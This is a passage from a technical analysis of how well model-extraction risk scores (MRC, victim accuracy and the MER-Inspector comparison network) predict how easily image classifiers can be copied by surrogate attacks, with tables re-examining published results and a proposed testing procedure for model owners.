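| CIFAR-100 (L = 20, 40) | 0.00390 | – | 0.00008 |

Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 multiplies the score by more than five on STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs, and leaves it unchanged on FashionMNIST. A sudden rise shows that the score hasn't settled and that a different L might change the ranking. It doesn't prove an error, since new images can reveal complexity that the smaller sample missed.

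Zhang and colleagues publish one score for each model and setting, so their tables don't show how much the score would vary if they repeated the calculation. An owner should fix the main settings before looking at any ranking, then recompute the scores in double precision with at least three values of L and three of q. Repeating the calculation on several random samples of images shows how much the scores depend on the sample. Retraining the victim from several random seeds shows how much they depend on chance in training, though this may cost too much for a large model. If two candidates swap ranks in any of these checks, the owner should treat MRC as unable to separate them.

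## Using the model's own accuracy as a risk signal

The model's accuracy on its test set is a risk score that takes much less computation than MRC. Zhang and colleagues call it victim model accuracy (VMA) and treat a high value as a sign of high extraction risk. To measure it, an owner runs the test images through the model once, which most owners have already done. The owner doesn't need to compute a kernel or have the initial parameters.

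The measurement is also precise. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 94%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.24 percentage points. But accuracy is hard to interpret as a risk signal, because researchers have found strong correlations between a model's accuracy and the success of attacks on it, some positive and others negative.

### Why accuracy might track fidelity

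An accurate model's answers mostly follow a pattern that another model can learn, such as "cat" for pictures of cats, while its mistakes are more haphazard and so harder to imitate. Jagielski and colleagues found some support for this on Fashion-MNIST. They ranked the test images by how typical each was of its class, then counted how many of 90 surrogates agreed with the victim on each image. Nearly all 90 agreed with it on roughly the most typical half of the images, as ranked by the two best measures of typicality.

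This argument is weaker for an attacker who queries the victim's own training images. A well-trained victim labels nearly all of those correctly, so victims with test accuracies of 91% and 95% would give the attacker almost the same labels. The victims differ mainly on new images, which are the ones used to measure fidelity.

On those images, the two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree. Let v be the victim's accuracy and s the surrogate's. As with DenseNet201 and LeViT-384, both models must be right on at least v + s − 1 of the inputs. They must also disagree on at least the difference between their accuracies. So:

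v + s − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |v − s|

The table shows the possible range of fidelity for a strong and a weak surrogate.

| Surrogate's accuracy | Victim at 70% | Victim at 80% | Victim at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65–75% | 75–85% | 90–100% |
| 75% | 45–95% | 55–95% | 70–80% |

The strong surrogate agrees more often with the more accurate victims. The weak surrogate might match the 70%-accurate victim on 95% of inputs, but it can't match the 95%-accurate victim on more than 80% of them. So an attacker's copy of an accurate victim can have high or low fidelity, depending on how good a model the attacker can train.

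### Evidence that accurate models are easier to copy

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.9364 between VMA and fidelity. They also report a Kendall correlation of 0.85, which means that VMA and fidelity rank 92.5% of model pairs in the same order if there are no ties. They don't say which models these figures cover, but their results for the 16 CIFAR-10 victims give similar values, with a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and 110 of 120 pairs in the same order.

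Accuracy correctly orders all 93 pairs of models from different families but only 17 of the 27 pairs within a family. MRC at its default settings correctly orders 25 of those 27. Accuracy gets all three ResNet pairs wrong.

The four LeViT models also strongly affect the Pearson correlation. On CIFAR-10 they have accuracies of 81% to 84% and fidelities of 72% to 73%, while the other twelve models have accuracies of 91% to 95% and fidelities of 80% to 90%. Two groups this far apart produce a high correlation almost regardless of the pattern inside each group. The next table gives the Pearson correlations from Zhang and colleagues' published results, with and without LeViT.

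| Dataset | All 16 models | Without LeViT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| STL-10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The correlation is positive in every case, but on STL-10 it falls by half when the LeViT models are excluded. On FashionMNIST it is modest even when they are included, partly because all 16 fidelities lie between 92.5% and 94.8%.

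### The opposite result on public models

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study, by a different group led by another Zhang, as showing a significant correlation between VMA and both the accuracy and fidelity of surrogates. The correlations that study found were mostly negative.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *SECURITYNET* that security researchers usually test attacks on models they trained themselves, often without much tuning. *SECURITYNET* instead collected 910 image classifiers that others had trained and published. Its main extraction experiments used 389 "benchmark" models, most of which their developers had trained for the highest possible accuracy.

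They attacked every model in the same way. The attacker queried the victim with half of its training set, received full probabilities and trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on the answers for 30 passes. They then compared each victim's accuracy with its surrogate's accuracy, which they call attack accuracy:

| Dataset | Pearson correlation between victim accuracy and attack accuracy |
|---|---|
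| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | −0.603 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.693 |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | −0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.873 |

For most ImageNet-1k models with an accuracy above 75%, the surrogate's accuracy was at most 40%. For RegNetY-320, which has about 146 million parameters, the surrogate's accuracy was 25.6%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues say that Jagielski and colleagues had already observed this negative correlation. The closest result in that earlier work concerns a different kind of attack, which recovers the weights directly. As the victims grew from 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, their accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 97.2% to 98.3% and the fidelity of the copies fell from 100% to 99.31%. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such losses to rare numerical errors that become more common as the number of weights grows, an explanation that does not involve the victim's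 accuracy.

### Attack accuracy and fidelity

The SecurityNet correlations use attack accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues' use fidelity. The two measures have a correlation of 0.991 across all 389 models, but this doesn't show that they are interchangeable within a dataset, because the models span five datasets of very different difficulty and both measures are higher on easy ones.

Even so, the correlations with fidelity would probably also be negative. Surrogates usually have slightly higher fidelity than accuracy because they copy some of the victim's mistakes, and a more accurate victim has fewer mistakes to copy. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, fidelity exceeds accuracy by 1.08 points for ResNet20 and by 0.34 points for the more accurate ResNet44. If attack accuracy falls as victims improve, fidelity should fall at least as fast.

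The study's one strong positive correlation depends much more on the choice of measure. Zhang, Li and colleagues also attacked "security models", which researchers had published with papers on trustworthy machine learning. On CIFAR-10, these models fell into two clusters. The correlation was −0.362 in the more accurate cluster, similar to the benchmark models, and 0.998 in the less accurate one.

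Many models in the less accurate cluster had high-fidelity surrogates, and a surrogate that nearly always agrees with its victim must have nearly the same accuracy. At 95% fidelity, the surrogate of a victim with 70% accuracy scores between 65% and 75%, and the surrogate of a victim with 80% accuracy scores between 75% and 85%. Attack accuracy then rises with victim accuracy even though fidelity is the same. The value of 0.998 may therefore show only that the surrogates' accuracy was close to their victims', so it is poor evidence that an accurate victim is easier to imitate.

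### How strong was the attack?

The SecurityNet attack was weak compared with those in other work. On CIFAR-10, it used 25,000 queries, but the surrogates' average accuracy was 79.6% of the victims' average, so it was below 80% in absolute terms. Jagielski and colleagues' standard attack reached 86.51% accuracy with 4,000 queries, against a victim that scored 95.75%.

When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 surrogate with a larger network, WRN-50, attack accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that a more complex surrogate doesn't help, but the larger network may have needed different settings or more than thirty training passes. Nobody has tested this by training both surrogates until they stop improving.

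An owner therefore shouldn't take the 25.6% result as evidence that large, accurate models are safe. A surrogate with more training might do much better against RegNetY-320, and the negative correlation might then weaken or disappear.

### What could reverse the sign

The two studies differ in several ways, so their results alone can't show which difference matters. The three main candidates are still hypotheses.

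Zhang and colleagues gave each surrogate its victim's architecture. If an architecture learns a dataset well, both victim and surrogate benefit, so accuracy and fidelity rise together. LeViT trains badly on CIFAR-10, which lowers both. Using the same surrogate architecture for every victim removes this common cause, but the surrogate may also fall further behind as victims improve, which limits the fidelity it can reach. That would not by itself explain why the surrogates' own accuracy fell in the SecurityNet experiments. More accurate victims might give less informative probabilities, or their functions might be harder for a small network to fit, but the study tested neither idea.

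**How fully the victims were trained.** Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that the sign changes mainly because their less accurate security models were not trained as fully as their benchmark models. They used the same surrogate architecture for both groups, so the surrogate alone can't explain the change. By their standard, the 16 victims in the MER-Inspector experiments also look undertrained. They average about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.5% for the public benchmark models, although some of that gap may come from the choice of architectures.

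However, most of the security models came from research on adversarial examples. Developers often train such models on altered images to make them robust, which can greatly reduce accuracy even when done carefully. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet20 this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.94% to 77.59%, and its surrogate's fidelity fell from 81.35% to 77.37%. Accuracy and surrogate fidelity also fell for ResNet32 and ResNet44. The less accurate cluster may therefore be unusual because of what its models learned to do, rather than because their developers stopped training too early.

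Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) report another positive result in *ML-Doctor*, but it doesn't separate the first two explanations. They trained their own victim models and assumed the attacker knows the architecture. They found that victims more exposed to membership inference were less exposed to extraction, with a correlation of −0.821, and attributed this to overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that all these victims scored 100% on their training data. For such models, more overfitting means lower test accuracy, so a negative correlation between overfitting and extraction is a positive one between test accuracy and extraction.

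Pooling several model families in one correlation mixes differences between families with differences within them. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the differences between families are large and mostly positive. The public models also come from many families, but their correlations are negative, so the result of pooling depends on which families the researchers include.

Pooling datasets is even more misleading. Liu and colleagues extracted ResNet18 models with 92.7% fidelity on Fashion-MNIST and 52.4% on STL-10. Easy tasks give both accurate victim models and faithful copies, so a chart that combined the datasets could slope upwards even if accuracy and fidelity were negatively related within each one.

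### Deeper and wider networks

Zhang and colleagues notice that the positive relationship weakens or reverses within families, and they put this down to the small differences in accuracy between related models. Small differences would make the order unreliable, but they wouldn't produce errors in a consistent direction. The ResNet results on CIFAR-10 run exactly the wrong way:

| Victim | Accuracy | Fidelity of its surrogate |
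|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.94% | 81.35% |
| ResNet32 | 91.66% | 80.88% |
| ResNet44 | 92.41% | 80.31% |

Each figure comes from one victim model, so randomness in training could explain a drop of about one point in fidelity. But similar reversals appear on other datasets. The next table shows how accuracy and fidelity change, in percentage points, when a network gets deeper or wider. WideResNet22-2 has 22 layers and twice the usual width.

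| Dataset | ResNet20 to ResNet44 (deeper) | WideResNet22-2 to 40-2 (deeper) | WideResNet22-2 to 22-8 (wider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy +1.47, fidelity −1.04 | accuracy +0.49, fidelity −2.78 | accuracy +1.65, fidelity +2.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy +2.49, fidelity −5.67 | accuracy +1.81, fidelity −4.07 | accuracy +6.92, fidelity +11.22 |
| STL-10 | accuracy +0.58, fidelity −3.99 | accuracy +1.36, fidelity −0.91 | accuracy +3.39, fidelity +7.04 |
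| FashionMNIST | accuracy +0.39, fidelity −0.80 | accuracy +0.34, fidelity −0.71 | accuracy +0.17, fidelity +0.68 |
| CelebA | accuracy +0.40, fidelity +0.96 | accuracy −0.95, fidelity +0.53 | accuracy +0.90, fidelity +6.74 |

Adding depth moved accuracy and fidelity in opposite directions in nine of the ten comparisons, while adding width raised both in all five. Whether accuracy and fidelity rise together therefore depends on how the owner made the model more accurate, even when the researchers, the attack and the training method stay the same.

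Each surrogate shared its victim's architecture, so matching architectures doesn't guarantee a positive relationship. A deeper victim may compute a function that is harder to copy, or a deeper surrogate may need more training, since the surrogates had 100 passes through the data and these victims had 200. Attacking the deep and shallow victims with the same surrogate would help distinguish these explanations. If fidelity still fell with depth, the victim would probably be the cause.

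### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out what determines the sign, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time. They could train twelve architectures from several families in three ways (briefly, with a standard recipe, and with careful tuning), which would give 36 victims for one dataset. They could then attack every victim with its own architecture, with a ResNet-18, and with one strong fixed network, using the same queries each time and training every surrogate until it stops improving.

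With three random seeds for each attack, the experiment would need 324 surrogates. Zhang and colleagues needed 2,980 seconds for their largest network, and at that rate the surrogates would take about 270 hours on their hardware. Training and tuning the victims would add to that, but a university laboratory could still run the whole experiment.

The researchers should report fidelity as well as attack accuracy, and calculate correlations both within and across families. If the sign of the correlation changed with the surrogate while the victims stayed the same, the surrogate's architecture would explain the change. If the sign differed between the briefly trained and the tuned victims under every surrogate, the level of training would explain the difference. If the correlation was positive across families but negative within them for every surrogate and level of training, pooling the families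 would explain the high correlation in the MER-Inspector results.

### When an owner can use accuracy

Until someone runs such an experiment, accuracy is most useful for roughly comparing models from different families that were trained on the same data with similar care. The owner should measure all of them on the same test images and assume the same attacker for each. Most of the evidence that high accuracy means high risk concerns attackers who use the victim's own architecture. If the likely attacker has a small model and little computing power, the SecurityNet results suggest that the more accurate models could be at lower risk.

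A large difference in accuracy is more informative than a small one, but no fixed threshold makes the comparison reliable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ordered every pair correctly when the difference was more than 1.47 points. On CIFAR-100, LeViT-256 was 6.22 points more accurate than LeViT-128, yet its surrogate's fidelity was a point lower. Accuracy can also give the wrong order for models from different families. On STL-10, WideResNet22-8 was 3.32 points more accurate than ResNet20, but its surrogate's fidelity was 2.25 points lower.

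Accuracy is a poor guide to extraction risk among versions of one network that differ in depth, so their owner needs another score, such as MRC, or a trial attack. Accuracy is also unsuitable for comparing the risk of models trained for different tasks, or for predicting how a change to one model will affect its risk. If a company adds layers to a ResNet and gains a point of accuracy, that gain is not good evidence that the new version is easier to copy.

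## Ranking two models with both scores

Accuracy is a weak predictor of extraction risk among models of the same family, while most of MRC's errors occur in comparisons between families. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two scores in MER-Inspector (Model Extraction Risk Inspector), which compares two models trained on the same data.

### How MER-Inspector works

The owner measures the accuracy (VMA) and MRC of both models, A and B. A small neural network then receives these four numbers, along with the differences between the models in accuracy and in MRC. It has three hidden layers, with 64, 64 and 32 units, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means A is easier to extract, and a value near 1 means B is.

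For example, A might be WideResNet22-2 and B WideResNet34-2, both trained on CIFAR-10. With accuracy written as a fraction, the six inputs are 0.9297, 0.00350, 0.9363, 0.00444, −0.0066 and −0.00094. The correct output is 0, because A's surrogate had the higher fidelity.

The differences add no information, since the network could learn to subtract the scores, but including them raised the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 86.25% to 89.58%.

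To train the network, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of models with known rankings. They trained 16 architectures from four families on each of five datasets, attacked the resulting 80 victims with the worst-case attack, and recorded the surrogates' fidelities. Each dataset gives 120 pairs, for a total of 600, and including each pair in both orders makes 1,200 examples. Of these, 270 compare models from the same family and 930 from different families. They used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.

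### Results on the test pairs

The table shows how many test pairs the network ordered correctly when given accuracy alone, MRC alone, or both. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and test set sizes. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

| Pairs compared | Test pairs | VMA only | MRC only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a family | 54 | 29 (53.70%) | 48 (88.89%) | 43 (79.63%) |
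| Across families | 186 | 167 (89.78%) | 103 (55.38%) | 173 (93.01%) |
| All | 240 | 204 (85.00%) | 169 (70.42%) | 215 (89.58%) |

The first two rows don't add up to the third, probably because Zhang and colleagues split each collection of pairs separately and trained a new network for each.

Accuracy was barely better than guessing within families, and MRC was barely better than guessing across families. Using both scores ranked the most pairs correctly overall, 11 more than accuracy alone. But within families, the network did worse with both scores than with MRC alone, even though it could have ignored accuracy. It had only 216 within-family examples to learn from and may have picked up patterns in the accuracies that didn't hold for the test pairs.

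The scale of the inputs may also matter. In the WideResNet example, the difference in accuracy is seven times the difference in MRC, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention rescaling the scores. A network usually learns more slowly from inputs that vary little. An owner who trains a comparison network should therefore rescale each score first, for example by dividing it by its standard deviation.

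### Three pairs from CIFAR-10

Individual pairs show how each score can succeed or fail.

| Pair | VMA | MRC | Surrogate's fidelity | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet22-2 | 92.97% | 0.00350 | 86.01% | MRC |
| WideResNet34-2 | 93.63% | 0.00444 | 83.65% | |
| WideResNet22-8 | 94.62% | 0.00135 | 88.58% | VMA |
| DenseNet169 | 94.67% | 0.00204 | 89.24% | |
| LeViT-256 | 83.62% | 0.00110 | 73.47% | VMA |
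| DenseNet201 | 94.85% | 0.00181 | 89.69% | |

The two WideResNets have the same width, but one has 12 more layers. The deeper network has a higher MRC, which suggests it is harder to copy, and its surrogate's fidelity is more than two points lower. An owner who relied on accuracy would expect the deeper network to be easier to copy, because it is more accurate.

WideResNet22-8 has a lower MRC than DenseNet169 but is slightly harder to copy. Accuracy ranks them correctly, but their accuracies differ by only 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 test images, so the correct ranking could easily be luck.

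MRC badly misranks LeViT-256. LeViT-256 has the lowest score of the 16 models, which should make it the easiest to copy, but its surrogate's fidelity is 16 points lower than that of DenseNet201's surrogate. An owner who released DenseNet201 because of its higher MRC would have chosen the easiest model to copy on CIFAR-10.

### A rule with two lines

Zhang and colleagues observe that MRC works for models with similar structures and that accuracy works when models differ more. An owner can apply this directly, without training a network:

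1. If the models belong to the same family, treat the one with the lower MRC as easier to extract.
2. If they belong to different families, treat the one with the higher accuracy as easier to extract.

Based on the published rates, this rule would correctly rank 48 of the 54 pairs within families and 167 of the 186 pairs across families. The total is 215 out of 240, or 89.58%, the same as the trained network. Unlike the network, the rule uses whether the two models share a family, but an owner always knows this.

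The published rates come from networks trained on one score at a time, so the next table also checks the rule on the raw scores. It covers all 600 pairs, uses the default MRC settings, and counts ties as failures.

| Dataset | Within families (27 pairs): MRC | Within families: VMA | Across families (93 pairs): MRC | Across families: VMA | Two-line rule (120 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 17 | 33 | 93 | 118 |
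| CelebA | 24 | 19 | 36 | 90 | 114 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 17 | 55 | 87 | 108 |
| STL-10 | 24 | 15 | 60 | 76 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | 20 | 11 | 67 | 72 | 92 |
| Total | 114 of 135 | 79 of 135 | 251 of 465 | 418 of 465 | 532 of 600 |

The rule orders 88.7% of the pairs correctly, so the trained network adds little or nothing to it. The rule is also easier to inspect, because when it gives a surprising answer, the owner can see which score produced it and how close the two values were.

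The rule's success rate ranges from 77% on FashionMNIST to 98% on CIFAR-10. Errors on FashionMNIST matter less because all 16 fidelities there lie within 2.3 points of one another. Errors on STL-10 are more serious. Accuracy correctly orders only four of the 18 pairs of a ResNet and a WideResNet there, while MRC correctly orders 16, so the rule uses the wrong score for those two families.

The rule can also rank three models in a circle. On STL-10, ResNet32 counts as easier to extract than ResNet44 because its MRC is lower, and ResNet44 counts as easier than WideResNet22-2 because it is more accurate. But WideResNet22-2 counts as easier than ResNet32 because it is slightly more accurate. The design of the trained network doesn't rule out such circles either. An owner who finds one should treat the three models as unranked.

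The second line also depends on the conditions of these experiments. Accuracy and extraction success were negatively correlated among SecurityNet's public models, so higher accuracy may not mean higher risk for a carefully tuned model.

### How much depends on LeViT

LeViT, the only transformer family in the experiments, appears in 240 of the 465 pairs of models from different families. Splitting the 465 pairs into those with and without a LeViT model changes the comparison between the two scores considerably.

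| Pairs across families | MRC correct | VMA correct |
|---|---|---|
| One model is a LeViT | 76 of 240 (32%) | 227 of 240 (95%) |
| Neither model is a LeViT | 175 of 225 (78%) | 191 of 225 (85%) |

MRC does worse than guessing on pairs that include a LeViT model and fairly well on the others. Differences in kernel scale may partly explain this, but nobody has tested these 80 victims with the adjusted score from Harutyunyan and colleagues, which corrects for scale.

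The 12 convolutional architectures alone form 330 pairs within and across families. MRC orders 269 of these pairs correctly (82%), accuracy orders 254 (77%), and the two-line rule orders 285 (86%). So accuracy's large overall lead over MRC comes from one family that trains poorly on most of these datasets. An owner could reasonably use MRC alone to choose between convolutional networks, but should not use it at all to compare a transformer with a convolutional network.

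### Other attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained comparison network on the weaker attackers mentioned earlier, who used CIFAR-100 images, saw only labels or had a budget of 20,000 queries. For the limited budget, they tried two query strategies. One picked the most uncertain images, and the other, called K-center, picked a widely spread set.

| Attack | All pairs: VMA | All pairs: MRC | All pairs: both | Within families: VMA | Within families: MRC | Within families: both |
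|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 queries | 88.33% | 55.00% | 90.42% | 55.56% | 75.93% | 72.22% |
| Labels only | 91.67% | 51.67% | 92.08% | 72.22% | 68.52% | 79.63% |
| 20,000 uncertain images | 91.25% | 52.50% | 91.25% | 64.81% | 72.22% | 72.22% |
| 20,000 spread-out images | 90.00% | 52.50% | 91.25% | 57.41% | 72.22% | 72.22% |

Overall, MRC alone is only slightly better than guessing. Using it alongside accuracy improves the result by 0 to 2.1 percentage points, or at most five pairs in 240. The two-line rule, calculated from the published rates as before, would score 92.5%, 90.8%, 93.3% and 93.3% on the four attacks, better than the network with both scores on three of them.

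MRC's drop from 70.42% in the main test is more likely due to the choice of victims than to the change of attack. The percentages fit a test on all 240 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 models, and on CIFAR-10 the raw MRC scores order only 58 of the 120 pairs correctly even for the original attack. Most of those errors involve LeViT.

The within-family results do suggest a real decline. For the original attack, MRC orders 25 of the 27 CIFAR-10 pairs correctly, or 93%. For the other attacks, its rate is between 69% and 76%. MRC still orders more pairs correctly than accuracy does on three of the four attacks, but it orders fewer correctly when the attacker sees only labels.

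Both scores depend only on the victim, so the network ranks a pair of models the same way whatever the attack, and only the correct ranking can change. These tests therefore measure how much the order of the victims stays the same across attacks. The high results for accuracy suggest that the order across families hardly changes, which is useful to an owner who can't predict the attack. But if the test used all the CIFAR-10 pairs, most of them were probably also in the network's training data, labelled with their order under the original attack. A network that had memorised those labels would do well here without having learned anything about extraction risk.

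### Many pairs from few models

The 1,200 examples come from only 80 victims, and reversing a pair adds no new information. The pairs also overlap, so if one DenseNet had unusually high fidelity by chance, it would affect all 15 of its comparisons. A standard margin of error, which assumes 240 independent tests, would therefore be too narrow.

Small families add to the problem because a random ordering of three models is perfect one time in six. The ResNet and DenseNet families, each tested on five datasets, give ten rankings. MRC got five of them exactly right, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The probability of getting at least five right by chance would be about 1.5% if the ten rankings were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same architectures recur on every dataset.

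The differences in fidelity within a family can also be too small to trust. On CIFAR-10, ResNet32's fidelity differs from ResNet20's by 0.47 points and from ResNet44's by 0.57. With 10,000 test images, such a difference has a standard error of about 0.55 points if the errors in the two fidelities are independent, so each gap is about one standard error. Testing all the models on the same images may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but a different set of images could still reverse the order of two models with neighbouring ranks.

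### Chance in training

Each architecture has only one victim per dataset, so luck in training could also affect the results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports 60,000 training runs of the same kind of ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. In the longest training runs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Two runs of the same network would typically differ by about 0.2 points, four times the difference between WideResNet22-8 and DenseNet169.

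Most of this variation came from the limited number of test images, not from real differences in quality. Jordan split the test set in two and found that the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. An owner comparing two models with nearly equal accuracy would therefore learn more from extra test images than from picking the highest-scoring of several training runs.

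The amount of variation depends on the network and how it is trained. In 500 runs of another small network on CIFAR-10, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%.

A security score can vary much more across training seeds than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness. A model is certifiably robust on an input if a proof shows that no small change to the input would alter the model's label. The standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for accuracy in an earlier ImageNet experiment with 50 seeds. MRC is a different score and may vary much less, but only repeated runs could show this.

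### Overlap between training and test pairs

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept both orders of a pair on the same side of the split. If they divided the 1,200 examples at random, about 80% of the test examples would also have appeared in the training set with the models swapped, so the network would already have been given their answers.

Even if both orders of a pair stayed together, nearly every model in the test pairs would also have appeared in training pairs. Biologists have faced this problem when predicting which drugs act on which proteins, or which genes interact. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, warned about it and listed more than fifty studies that used methods of this kind. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* summarises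 their finding that models did significantly better when the genes in the test pairs were also in the training set.

In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) show that results on ordinary random splits can be misleading. On these splits, their simple predictors matched sophisticated models even though they ignored the drug and used only how often a protein had appeared in positive pairs. On a test set balanced so that each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative pairs, the simple predictors fell close to chance and the sophisticated models also did much worse.

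MER-Inspector's network could take a similar shortcut. Two scores are usually enough to identify one of the 80 victims, and the network has about 6,700 adjustable parameters, so it could learn that a model with certain scores is usually the easier one to extract. That would help it rank the test pairs but not an owner's new model.

This could have only a limited effect, because the two-line rule involves no training and still orders 88.7% of all pairs correctly. Most of the network's 89.58% must therefore reflect information in the scores. The result for MRC alone is more suspicious, because the network ordered 70.42% of the test pairs correctly, while ranking by the raw score orders only 60.8% of all pairs correctly. The network might have learned a real but more complicated pattern, or it might have learned to recognise individual models. Testing it on architectures that were not in its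 training data would distinguish the two.

### Does MRC add anything to the architecture's name?

The best evidence for MRC is its consistency within families. It orders more pairs within a family correctly than accuracy does on all five datasets, and 84% of them in total. The result for WideResNets is especially hard to attribute to luck. A random score would have a 1 in 120 chance of ordering the six models with at most one error in the 15 pairs, and MRC did so on four of the five datasets.

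However, wider networks were generally easier to copy and deeper ones harder, so an owner could predict much of this order without computing a kernel. The owner could rank the ResNets and WideResNets by name, treating the wider network as easier to extract, or the shallower one if the widths are equal. This rule orders 78 of the 90 pairs correctly, only six fewer than MRC, although the comparison favours the rule because it comes from the same results it is tested on. In the DenseNet and LeViT families, where depth and width are harder to separate, MRC orders 30 of 45 pairs correctly.

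Depth and width can't explain some results. On CelebA, ranking the three ResNets by depth gives the wrong order because ResNet32, the middle one, is the easiest to copy. MRC ranks all three correctly.

The adversarially trained ResNets provide a more demanding test, since each has the same architecture as an ordinary version.

| CIFAR-10 victim | Training | VMA | MRC | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
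| ResNet20 | Standard | 90.94% | 0.00353 | 81.35% |
| ResNet32 | Standard | 91.66% | 0.00405 | 80.88% |
| ResNet44 | Standard | 92.41% | 0.00736 | 80.31% |
| ResNet44 | Adversarial | 82.29% | 0.00994 | 77.69% |
| ResNet20 | Adversarial | 77.59% | 0.01418 | 77.37% |
| ResNet32 | Adversarial | 76.30% | 0.01500 | 73.66% |

MRC puts all six models in the right order, while accuracy gets all three pairs of standard models wrong. Nine of the 15 comparisons are easy because of the large gap between the two kinds of training, and some of the others are within the margin of error. Still, in this small test MRC could rank two versions of the same network, which an owner can't do from the network's name.

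## Testing a risk score against attacks of one's own

Nearly all the evidence for MRC comes from 80 victims that one research group trained and attacked. An owner whose models or data differ can check whether a score works for them by running attacks of their own. This takes a collection of test models, because a single release candidate gives no pairs to rank. A sound test has six steps:

1. Before running any attack, write down the scores, their settings and whether a high value should mean high or low risk.
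2. Train several architectures from each of several families, on more than one dataset.
3. Attack every model with a few attacks that differ in data, in the outputs they see and in the surrogate's architecture, and train at least three surrogates for each combination.
4. Keep some whole families and at least one dataset aside until every choice about the scores is final.
5. Compare the scores with trivial baselines on the same pairs.
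6. Report the share of pairs ranked correctly, with an interval that allows for pairs that share a model.

### Which attacks to run

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested which of an attacker's choices matter. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a small network called SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked each classifier in 180 ways, using only the labels it returned. The attacks covered every combination of three surrogate architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The images came from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a harder collection with the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion.

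The table shows some of their results against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| What the attacker varies | What stays the same | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Images: CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, generated | ResNet-18 surrogate, 45,000 queries | 93.40%, 89.64%, 77.28% |
| Budget: 45,000, 10,000, 1,000 queries | ResNet-18 surrogate, CIFAR-10 images | 93.40%, 91.01%, 82.50% |
| Surrogate: ResNet-34, ResNet-18, SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 images, 45,000 queries | 93.50%, 93.40%, 91.41% |
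| Surrogate: ResNet-34, ResNet-18, SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 queries | 78.74%, 82.50%, 51.01% |
| Query choice: random, active learning | ResNet-18 surrogate, 10,000 generated images | 73.40%, 78.55% |

The source of the images and the query budget made large differences. The choice of surrogate mattered little with 45,000 queries but a great deal with 1,000. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because both ResNet surrogates started from ImageNet weights and SimpleNet did not. Strategic query selection mattered least. With generated images, it changed fidelity by between -3.8 and +5.6 points.

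An owner with limited computing time should therefore vary the images and the budget first. Running many published attacks may add less variety than it seems to. The four attacks in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), for example, all train a surrogate, make new inputs, label them with the victim and repeat. They differ only in how they make the new inputs.

The same experiments show why a ranking needs to be tested against more than one attack. Here are the fidelities for all three victims at 45,000 queries, with each victim's accuracy in the heading.

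| Surrogate and images | SimpleNet (91.76%) | ResNet-34, from scratch (93.61%) | ResNet-34, pre-trained (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| ResNet-18, generated | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |
| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| SimpleNet, generated | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |

The pre-trained ResNet-34 is the easiest victim to copy for an attacker with real photographs and a ResNet-18, and the hardest for an attacker with generated pictures. A score computed from the victim alone ranks the victims in only one order, so it must be wrong for one of these attackers. Zhang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 images had suggested that the order stays the same when the data changes, but evidently it can change.

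Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber suggest that a surrogate trained from scratch is better at copying victims that were also trained from scratch. That fits the SimpleNet rows, but it doesn't explain why the pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogate also did worst against the pre-trained victim when it learned from generated pictures.

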